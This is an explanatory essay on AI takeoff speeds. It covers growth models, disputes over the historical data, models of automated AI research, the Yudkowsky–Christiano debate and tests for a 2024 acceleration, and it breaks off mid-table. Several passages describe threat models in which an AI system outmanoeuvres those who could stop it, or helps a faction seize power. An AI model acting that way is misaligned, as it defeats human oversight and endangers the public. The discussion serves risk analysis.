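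Christiano thought it fairly likely that takeoff would count as fast under some reasonable ways of valuing output and slow under others. For example, AI research might earn little revenue in a year even if it made enormous later growth possible. If accountants valued that research at what it would eventually be worth, output would start to rise earlier and a fast takeoff would be unlikely. Two people can therefore disagree about whether takeoff will be slow or fast while expecting nearly the same future.

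### One hyperbola

For most of human history, world output grew so slowly that a person would not have noticed any change in a lifetime, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019. Economists have described this acceleration in two main ways, as a single curve and as a series of separate stages.

The single curve is a hyperbola, and its general equation is

growth rate of y = s · y^B

where y is world output or population, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. For any positive B, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

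Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave an economic reason for such a curve. A larger population has more people to think of ideas, and any number of people can use an idea without using it up, so technology improves faster. Before modern times, better technology mainly allowed more people to survive, and they had more ideas. The theory implies that a population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. Kremer reported that this held over most of history. He also found that, among societies without technological contact with one another, those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth.

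In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. But by 2020, world population growth had slowed to about 1% a year.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added random shocks to the equation, so that an epidemic, for example, could delay an invention by centuries. Using estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, he put B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. By this estimate, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

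Roodman calls that outcome crazy and does not take it as a literal forecast. He suggests that output might still rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the system might collapse if growth destroys something it needs, such as natural resources. He concludes more broadly that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Output per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, but he notes that standard theories produce steady growth only when economists assume it.

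The model fits the past closely. On Roodman's chart, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle undulations" around a straight line. Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, but only about a fifth would if the model had the right amount of randomness. This means the record is smoother than the model predicts. Part of the reason may be that scholars filled in much of the early record from their own ideas about how populations grow.

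Recent growth fits the hyperbola less well. Without random shocks, output following a hyperbola with B = 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth since 2000 had averaged 3.7%. A return to the hyperbola would therefore look like a jump or a steep acceleration compared with the trend of the last few decades, but like catching up on a chart of the last 10,000 years.

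This equation also links jumps in level to jumps in growth rate. The growth rate depends on the level of output, so it can jump only if the level does or if the equation itself changes. As long as the equation holds, a jump in level also raises the growth rate. With Roodman's value of B, a sudden 50% rise in output would raise it by about a quarter.

### A series of growth modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided history into stages, or modes, each with its own exponential rate of economic growth. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy, grows much faster than the rest, and eventually dominates. Hanson combined estimates of population and output going back two million years and fitted two versions of the model to them. One added four exponential curves together. The other used three, with an extra setting for each transition that controlled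 how sharp or gradual it was.

| Mode | Doubling time with four exponentials | Doubling time with three exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, dominant from 1730 | 58 years | not included |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

On this reading, the Industrial Revolution was a jump in rate, not in level. Growth became 57 times faster in the version with four exponentials and 144 times faster in the version with three, but the change took a long time. In the version with three, the setting that controls how sharp a transition is equals 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming. That is a sharp change, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. For the move to industry the setting is 0.094, close to zero, the value at which a transition would take forever. Hanson suggests that industry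 and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming. In this version industry does not outgrow the older economy until 2020, which explains how industry can have a doubling time of 6.3 years when the whole economy was doubling about every 15.

Hanson could not say what the unnamed mode in the other version stood for, and it seemed only to slow the transition from farming to industry. Without it, the fit was visibly much worse. So here too, even the model that treats the Industrial Revolution as a jump in rate needs some way to spread the jump over centuries.

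Hanson's average error was 1.8% with four exponentials and 1.7% with three, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers, a starting size and a growth rate for each, while a hyperbola has three. A model with more adjustable numbers usually fits better, whether or not it describes what happened.

### How good are the data?

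Kokotajlo's test on historical output seems at first to favour gradual change. He looked for periods in which output doubled without having already doubled within a span four times as long, and found only two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. By this standard the Industrial Revolution was slow, because each faster doubling followed others that had taken no more than four times as long. Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300, after shrinking for two centuries, but that period didn't qualify because of an earlier doubling.

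This agrees with Hanson's picture of a sharp change to farming and a gradual change to industry. The agreement is weak confirmation, because both analyses rely on estimates by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. Hanson used DeLong's series, and Kokotajlo took his figures from Wikipedia, which relies mostly on DeLong. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), DeLong built on Kremer's population figures. The other leading series, by Angus Maddison, draws heavily on a 1978 population atlas for all its estimates before 1500.

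In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reported that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Both of Kokotajlo's exceptions fall within that period, so they may reflect that paragraph's speculation more than actual changes in the ancient economy.

Garfinkel also examined several archaeological data sets that economists had apparently not used before, and the best-grounded ones gave weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. When he estimated a key number in Kremer's model from more recent data, the model sometimes no longer predicted hyperbolic growth. His reading on the history of agriculture also suggested that Kremer gave innovation too large a role in early growth. He concluded that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but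 that there was almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and that a one-off transition explained the evidence at least as well.

Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data. If estimates of world population in AD 1 are wrong by a factor of 1.5, for instance, the apparent acceleration between the ancient and medieval periods could disappear. But he thought that when data are bad, people should return to their prior beliefs, and he considered steady acceleration the simpler starting point. He also didn't trust radiocarbon dates as a measure of population growth in periods when people were changing how they lived and what they made. He argued that three plain exponentials fit the data since 1500 terribly, even though Garfinkel himself finds those data the most reliable.

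The better data rule out a very abrupt jump, because population growth rose for centuries before it reached modern rates. World population grew by about 0.09% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.18% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.41% between 1700 and 1820. Both a hyperbola and Hanson's gradual change of mode would produce this pattern. The two theories differ on whether growth was already accelerating in the thousands of years before 1500, and the figures for that period are close to guesses.

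### What each reading predicts for AI

If the hyperbola is right, AI would probably bring a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. Any hyperbola with B up to 2 meets his definition, and Roodman's estimate of B is far below 2. On a path that reaches infinity in 2047, again without random shocks, the first four-year doubling would run from about 2034 to 2038, and the first one-year doubling would begin around 2044. In between, annual growth would rise from 20% to 30% to 50% without a jump in level or in rate.

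Hanson's growth modes allow a more sudden change. If the next mode speeds up growth as much as earlier ones did, the three-mode model gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of the final version of his paper, Hanson measures this doubling time in days. The model with four exponentials gives a much wider range, from about 18 days to four years. Depending on which earlier mode is used for comparison, the current mode should have ended in 1963 or should end in 2032, 2066 or 2162.

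A sector that doubles every two weeks grows far faster than the line between slow and fast takeoff in Christiano's simple model, which is 3.2-fold growth a year, or a doubling about every seven months. If the sector mainly replaced the old economy, as farming replaced hunting, output would double within a year with no four-year doubling first. If it affected the old economy more as industry affected farming, the takeoff could still be slow. Christiano considers it reasonably plausible that AI will produce a milder version, an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. Once that part made up 10% of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and one or two years later about 10. He thought this was still unlikely to produce a fast takeoff, which fits his model because a doubling every year or two is slower than the dividing line.

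Garfinkel argues that if the Industrial Revolution was a single event and not part of a pattern, history gives less reason to expect another explosion of growth. Holden Karnofsky disagrees in *A note on historical economic growth*. His best guess is that even if history is a series of separate growth modes, extrapolating from it would still imply a good chance of explosive growth this century. But two transitions are very few to extrapolate from, especially when the evidence for the older one is so poor. They show that growth rates can rise a great deal, but not how often this happens or how large the next rise would be.

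Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that some curves rise faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. Such a curve could fit past world output about as well as a hyperbola but give a very different forecast for 2047. Much of the case for AI-driven growth therefore has to come from models of how AI would speed up research.

### Is output the right thing to measure?

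Kokotajlo later criticized the use of economic growth itself as a measure of takeoff. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that the point of no return matters most. This is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the loss of control, but they might depend on different abilities and follow after different delays, so one could come years before the other.

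He gives several ways in which people could lose control before the world economy speeds up. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could still be worth it to a political faction. Seizing power can also be faster than speeding up the economy, which would require companies to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival governments might also keep their best systems secret, or AI tools for persuasion might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on what to do.

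In two of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the speed of takeoff does not match the growth in output. In one, useful AI takes years to spread through the economy. People see it coming, many developers have similar systems, and smaller accidents give warning before the serious ones. Research then speeds up so much that output growth goes from 3% to 300% a year without a period of 30% growth in between. Christiano's definition makes this a fast takeoff, while Kokotajlo considers it slow. In the other scenario, a government seizes the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system soon outmanoeuvres anyone who might have stopped it, but because of its expense and the limits its makers set on what it can do, output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

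Kokotajlo would judge the speed of takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return. He would call it slower if there are smaller failures to learn from, the leading systems differ from one another, people are widely alarmed about AI, many groups are near the frontier, and the world has already become very strange. He accepts that this standard is much less precise than a doubling time. This standard also makes the speed of takeoff depend partly on how people react, so two identical curves of AI ability could count as takeoffs of different speeds.

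Output can also barely register a large advance in AI if the advance affects only some goods. Suppose AI makes half of the world's goods, by value, ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the rest unchanged. The same money then buys 1.8 times as much of every good. If the affected goods become ten thousand times cheaper, it still buys only about twice as much, because the unaffected goods now account for nearly the whole cost.

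Kokotajlo also points out that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans. He thinks it was fairly clear by then that they would dominate the world. But world output was still close to its old trend, and its growth did not really take off until about 1850. If AI resembles the Industrial Revolution, the decisive events could be over before economists notice any change.

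A critic replied that growth in Europe was already unusual by then. British population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, but by 0.39% between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, and that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought. The critic's figures for Spain fit Kokotajlo's argument better. Spain had conquered a vast American empire by 1700, but its population growth had risen only from 0.11% to 0.13% a year.

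The main objection rests on the delay between what AI can do and what the economy does with it, so it doesn't depend on what happened in 1700. The critic offered a modern version of the European story, in which US output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven. A cautious observer would accept that growth had changed for good only at the end of the seven-year doubling. Kokotajlo found this plausible, along with faster versions. Such a takeoff could still turn out to be slow by Christiano's definition, because the four-year doubling would not have begun by then.

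## What would cause a jump in level or in rate

Any forecast of how AI will speed up its own development needs an account of how research effort turns into progress. Economists usually assume that more effort brings faster progress, and that progress gets harder as people use up the easier discoveries. With these two assumptions, we can work out which proposed causes of a sudden takeoff would produce a jump in level and which would change the rate. A single cause can also look like a jump in rate at first and a jump in level later.

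### Effort and diminishing returns

Let A be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. A simple growth model is

growth rate of A = E^λ · A^(−β)

The growth rate here is proportional, as in "10% a year". The exponent λ measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

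With constant effort, progress therefore keeps slowing down, and a steady exponential trend needs growing effort. For example, if λ = 0.5, β = 1 and effort quadruples every year, E^λ doubles every year. If A also doubles every year, A^(−β) halves every year, so the two changes cancel and A keeps doubling. In general, when effort grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of A settles at λn/β.

Suppose effort suddenly becomes ten times as large and then goes on quadrupling every year as before. A step of size m immediately multiplies the growth rate of A by m^λ, which is about 3.2 when m is 10. But faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the growth rate falls back to its old value. The level of A remains higher than it would have been without the step, by a factor of m^(λ/β), which is also about 3.2 here because β is 1.

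| Years after the step | Growth rate compared with the old rate | Lead over the old trend, in years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 times | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.02 times | 1.6 |
| Eventually | the same | 1.7 |

An analyst who measured the pace of progress during the first few weeks would report that it had roughly tripled. Five years later, the chart would show two nearly parallel lines about 1.6 years apart, which is a jump in level. The lead eventually reaches 1.7 years, the time that effort would have taken to grow tenfold anyway. For any positive λ and β, a one-off increase in effort eventually brings later progress forward by as long as it brings the effort forward.

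The faster pace fades quickly in this example because the technology doubles every year. If it doubled every ten years, with the same λ and β, everything in the table would take ten times as long. After a decade, progress would still be 50% faster than before, and most observers would call that a jump in rate.

### Faster growth of effort, and feedback

A lasting jump in rate requires faster growth in effort, not just a single increase. If effort starts to grow sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold, n doubles, and so does λn/β. Eventually A quadruples every year instead of doubling, which is a slope ratio of 2. The change is gradual because the extra growth in effort takes time to build up. After one year progress is 1.6 times as fast as before, and after two years 1.9 times. Monthly data would show a smooth acceleration that levels off at a higher rate, but data from every fifth year would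 show a kink.

When AI systems do the research, effort also depends on A. If E rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). This is the equation of Roodman's hyperbola, with B equal to λ − β, so growth accelerates without limit when λ is greater than β. For example, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, all the rest follow within another two and a half years in the model. When λ equals β, growth is exponential, and when λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls despite the feedback.

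A feedback loop that is too weak to explode can still cause a lasting jump in rate if companies keep adding computers. Suppose that research effort is proportional to A multiplied by computing power, which grows at a steady rate k. The growth rate of A then settles at λk/(β − λ), compared with λk/β without the feedback. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the feedback doubles the rate. So AI speeding up AI research does not by itself imply growth without limit. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* likewise treats AI improving AI as one positive feedback loop among many, and examines when such loops accelerate.

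### The proposed causes

The table places five proposed causes of a break in this model.

| Cause | What changes | Likely break |
|---|---|---|
| An unusually large training run | One model gets more computing power | Jump in level |
| An unused stock of computing power | Many copies of a new system start work at once | Jump in level, with a temporary rise in rate if the copies do research |
| A missing ingredient | One last component makes the others useful | Jump in level |
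| A new training method | The same effort produces more progress | Temporary rise in rate, or a lasting one if β falls |
| Automated AI research | Effort rises with A | Rise in rate, without limit if λ is greater than β |

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. The developer of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, might therefore be able to run an enormous number of copies at once. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. AI Impacts thinks the argument that an overhang would cause a discontinuity rests on a confusion. Nearly every product, especially software, takes much more effort to design than to copy, yet large discontinuities are rare. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but each of those machines already has a slightly worse one. Likewise, copies of the first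 AGI would replace copies of a system that was almost as good. An overhang can therefore amplify a jump in ability that has some other cause, but it is hard to see how it could create one.

That other cause could be a missing ingredient. Martin and Eth's *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* compares this to a machine with missing gears. The likely example is whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain. An emulation project that is 99% complete presumably has far less than 99% of a brain's abilities.

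If no single part matters much, the size of the last step depends on how many breakthroughs remain. Martin and Eth suggest that AI has gone through about three major paradigms so far and perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. If human-level AI needs a similar number again, the last one will make AI only slightly more useful, but if it needs only a few, the last one could make AI much more useful. These numbers are only a starting point, because Martin and Eth have no settled definition of a breakthrough and assume for simplicity that all breakthroughs are about the same size.

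Some people expect a jump because they suspect that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things without causing discontinuities. It would change its mind if there were strong reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. A related argument is that the first version of a new technology can score high on some measure. The first aeroplane, for example, was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a tiny one first. But nobody cared about width. Important goals nearly always have a broader measure on which older technologies had already made progress. For instance, if AGI had some new trait that could transform the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit should jump too, and people have been working on that for a long time.

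A new training method is harder to classify. If it makes every researcher twice as productive but doesn't change λ or β, its effect in the growth model is the same as that of a one-off step in effort. Progress doubles in speed, then slows again, and ends up ahead by a fixed amount. The rate stays higher only if the method also lowers β, so that progress gets harder more slowly. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, may be an example of a temporary gain. Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had already scaled it up about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started from almost nothing. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. If he is right, some of the fast progress of that period came from a cheap expansion that nobody can repeat.

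### How gradual automation smooths the break

Automating AI research would raise effort and also tie it to A. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a rough calculation by Davidson of how large the effect could be. Suppose 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If progress is 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, the next doubling will take 4 million researcher-years. The developer could run 100 million copies of the AGI, each as productive as a person, on a tenth of the computing power used to train it. The copies would do that work in about two weeks, though Davidson puts the first doubling at roughly a month.

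This calculation assumes λ is 1, and the result depends heavily on that. The original 20,000 researchers would need 200 years for the same doubling, and 100 million copies are 5,000 times as many workers. If λ were 0.5, the copies would work only about 71 times as fast as the researchers and would need almost three years. Davidson's full model does include a penalty for adding parallel workers.

The calculation also has all the copies starting work on the same day. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, separate how suddenly AI-driven research replaces human-driven research from how much progress speeds up. The change could take anywhere from months to decades, and progress could end up twice or a hundred times as fast. They expect time lags to prevent an extremely sudden change. Training a new leading model takes about three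 months, putting a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years.

Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to take over research tasks a few at a time. Automation should be quickest for software, because the tasks are less varied, entirely virtual and well documented online. Estimates of the initial speed-up in software research range from 2 to 20 times, though Davidson and colleagues call them very speculative. Chip design would follow more slowly, and chip production more slowly still, so the overall rate would rise in several overlapping stages. But a very successful software stage could shorten the later stages by suddenly automating chip design and production.

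Suppose AI does a share f of research tasks instantly and people move to the remaining tasks. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is 1.25 times as fast when AI does 20% of the tasks, twice as fast at 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Gradual automation thus gives some warning, because research speeds up long before AI can do every task. The speed-up could still be abrupt near the end, since most of it comes from automating the last few tasks.

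Davidson's compute-centric model, which underlies his forecast of a three-year rise from 20% to 100% of jobs, treats these bottlenecks as less severe. It ranks AI systems by effective compute, the computing power used to train them, adjusted for better software. The length of the takeoff depends first on how many times more effective compute an AI needs to do all jobs than to do a fifth of them. Davidson's estimate runs from 10 times to a billion times, with most weight around 10,000 times. The model then uses a standard economic formula to determine how far AI labour can make up for shortages of other inputs. The formula's key parameter, ρ, is zero or higher when one input can replace another fairly easily, and negative when shortages hold up the work. Davidson uses −0.5, the value for the economic settings he considers most similar.

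His model contains one abrupt change. At a "wake-up" date, investors realise how important AI is, and spending on training begins to grow faster. In the growth model, this means E grows faster, which produces a jump in rate that lasts as long as spending keeps growing. Astral Codex Ten considers the single date a convenience and thinks investors are waking up gradually. When the blog experimented with the model's settings, most changes moved the date of AGI but still led to explosive progress. Assuming that extra researchers hardly help or that bottlenecks dominate completely could prevent the explosion, but the blog's impression was that this would require values that don't match most of the economy.

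The *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the research itself in more detail. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads and which is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The model starts from METR's time horizons and has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. In the second, its research taste (its skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results) improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Automating coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but the company has a limited number of computers to run them on, so further gains in coding matter less and less.

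The model's fastest takeoffs usually come from improvements in research taste alone. They require a doubling of effective compute to improve research taste by more than it raises the difficulty of finding the next idea, which is the same kind of inequality as λ > β. This condition holds in 38% of simulations with the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. With his settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of full coding automation and a 43% chance that it arrives within three years. He raises these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

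In a software intelligence explosion, AI keeps improving itself faster and faster without extra computing power. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates the chance of one mainly from how much more efficiently AI has come to achieve the same performance over time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* also weighs the feedback from better AI researchers against diminishing returns. It expects an initial rise in speed because companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, and it treats any further acceleration separately. The initial rise needs only a step increase in effort, while further acceleration needs λ to be greater than β.

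AI Impacts was not persuaded by the feedback argument in its general form, because positive feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate. It said quantitative models pointing to very fast growth could make the argument strong. Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model are attempts at this, but they are weaker evidence than their detail suggests. The AI Futures Project describes many of its model's inputs as intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one of these inputs, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

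New evidence can also change these forecasts a lot. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would match the best human researchers before 2029. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Within days of that estimate, every forecaster in the group expected AI to match the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

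### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long argued that AI could go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability very quickly, perhaps within hours. Hanson opposed him in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano has since become the main defender of gradual change. He and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in 2021.

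Much of their dispute concerns the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are biologically very similar, and the two species separated recently on an evolutionary timescale, but only humans build nuclear weapons and travel to the Moon. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that a small change in the design of a mind can produce an enormous change in what it can do. If so, AI may also be missing an ingredient that would make it far more capable.

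Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to do science, so large improvements in that ability went unused until they happened to help with reproduction. Companies do aim at useful intelligence and spend heavily on it, so they are much less likely to neglect such improvements. AI Impacts makes a similar argument and adds that a deliberate designer could probably have produced a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a human but somewhat less capable. It also doubts that individual intelligence explains most of human success. Language and the ability to share inventions may have mattered more.

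One version of the comparison is about size alone. Human brains are larger than those of other apes, so more computing power might bring disproportionate gains in AI. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time they neared human level. Extra hardware would cause a jump only if it suddenly became a cheap way to improve AI.

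Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to make than the better version. If the worse version is nearly as valuable and many people are trying, someone will make it first. He therefore expects an AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before one that is excellent at it. Yudkowsky thinks this overestimates markets. Investors may not recognise the right approach until it works, and a group that found it could get far ahead. He cites the poor preparation for Covid-19 as evidence that society often misses opportunities that look obvious afterwards.

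Readers of the debate also objected that people spent centuries breeding faster horses, but then cars overtook horses, which no extrapolation from horse breeding would have predicted. One reader argued that a jump in rate only requires people to discover a faster-improving method after a slower one and switch to it. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time, but said that the faster-improving method usually starts out worse, as the first cars did, and overtakes the old one only later, after which progress is faster "at least for a while".

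The objection that early versions are inferior rules out a jump in level, but not a jump in rate. Suppose an old method has an ability of 100 and improves by 10% a year, while a new one starts at 1 and doubles every year. The new method takes the lead after a little under eight years. The best available ability doesn't jump at that moment, but its slope on a logarithmic scale becomes about seven times steeper, even though neither method departs from its own trend. Anyone who charted the new method separately could have predicted the change in slope years in advance.

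The reader replied that nobody invests much in the new method while it is worse, so it could improve very quickly once money and people moved over. That would make the break sharper and harder to predict, because the method's early trend would understate its later pace. Christiano guessed in response that big jumps account for about 10% of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, on the algorithmic problems people care about, though he said his knowledge wasn't deep. The reader thought that rare inventions could matter far more than their number suggests. For a combined measure of AI ability, Christiano's position is stronger when many methods contribute, because a kink in one of them then changes the total only slightly.

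They also disagreed about whether the history of other technologies helps predict AI progress. Rob Bensinger, who took Yudkowsky's side on this, argued that physics alone determined how destructive the first atomic bomb would be, so the record of steam engines and telescopes could not help predict it. Rohin Shah replied that nuclear weapons relied on entirely new physics, which was a specific reason to expect a jump, and that he knew of nothing comparable in AI. Another participant, Nuño Sempere, had estimated from a separate survey that about 24% of technologies had discontinuities. Shah thought the probability for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%, partly because a jump near human level is a more specific prediction than a jump at some point.

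AI Impacts reached a similar conclusion after reviewing arguments that AGI differs from other technologies, although it called the question open. One argument is that a system needs many skills to replace a person, so by the time its weakest skill is good enough, its others may be far above human level. For example, a self-driving car that is safe enough for every road might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars arrive. AI Impacts answers that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. It adds that new technology can usually work alongside people before it replaces them. AI Impacts had not checked whether AlphaZero, a system that mastered several board games, was a discontinuity. It would consider further jumps more likely if AlphaZero was a discontinuity on a measure that people had already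 been trying to improve.

### A discontinuity without an explosion

Yudkowsky's case combines a missing ingredient with AI that improves itself, and it helps to judge the two separately. Martin and Eth define a discontinuity as a very large and sudden jump in ability around human level that does not come from self-improvement. They define an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop that makes progress nearly vertical over a large range. The explosion could begin well after AI reaches human level, following a period of slower growth. It could also come from hardware, if AI systems design better chips that allow more AI systems to run, even if no single system becomes much more intelligent.

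According to one summary of the main positions, Yudkowsky expects both a discontinuity and an explosion, Christiano expects only an explosion, and Hanson expects neither. None of these positions includes a discontinuity without an explosion, which is the combination closest to a pure jump in level. Because Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an explosion, they disagree mostly about what happens before the feedback becomes strong.

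For the same reason, Christiano can be a gradualist and still consider the risk very urgent. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano, who was on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. That is unusually early, even among people who worry about AI takeover.

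The two kinds of event also differ in who benefits. Martin and Eth think it highly likely that after a discontinuity one project would at first have the most capable AI, because one project would presumably make the jump before the others. An explosion could instead speed up all the leading projects together, so that none had a chance to pull ahead.

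## Testing data for a break: the acceleration of 2024

In 2024 the best AI models began to improve roughly twice as fast as before on two widely used measures, the ECI and METR's time horizon. Analysts mostly agree that progress on these measures sped up, but disagree about whether the change was a lasting jump in rate, a jump in both level and rate, or a one-time gain spread over about two years.

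### Three kinds of break

Economists met this problem earlier, in data on national output. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, asked whether shocks to an economy last. One view is that output fluctuates around a steady trend and returns to it after a recession. The other, called the unit root hypothesis, is that every shock moves output permanently. Perron showed that the standard tests cannot tell permanent shocks from a steady trend that broke once, however much data there is. When he allowed for a change in level at the crash of 1929 and a change in slope after the oil shock of 1973, he found that most of his series fluctuated around a trend.

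His three models match the equation for jumps in level and rate. The first allows only a jump in level (J); the second allows only a change in slope (d); and the third allows both. An analyst can fit all three to the same data and see whether the extra terms improve the fit enough to justify including them.

Perron treated the dates of the breaks as known. Zivot and Andrews objected in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock* that people single out 1929 and 1973 after seeing what happened to output in those years. When Zivot and Andrews let the data choose the dates and adjusted the test accordingly, the evidence weakened for many of the series.

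Choosing a break date after seeing the data makes the evidence for a break look stronger than it is, because the analyst has in effect tested many dates. If a test has a 5% chance of finding a break where there is none, ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real increase is smaller, but the analyst still needs a stricter threshold or new data that played no part in choosing the date.

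### The ECI and the time horizon

Most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years before the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI built the ECI to get around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Each model has an ability θ and each benchmark has a difficulty q, and the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − q)))

where s measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has a score of 130 by definition, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch in November 2026 to a Bayesian version of the index with better-justified estimates of uncertainty, but the analyses of the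 2024 break use the older version.

To measure the time horizon, METR timed people with relevant expertise on a varied set of software and reasoning tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time people take strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. For each model, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This is how long the tasks take people, and the model itself may finish them much faster.

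### A kink in April 2024

Segmented regression fits a line with a kink and estimates from the data where the kink goes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applied it to the best ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025, a period in which only 17 models set a record. For each of 5,000 possible dates, Epoch AI fitted two lines that met on that date, and it kept the date that gave the smallest squared errors. Because the lines had to meet, the model allowed a jump in rate but not in level.

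| | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before the break, in points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Rate after the break, in points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

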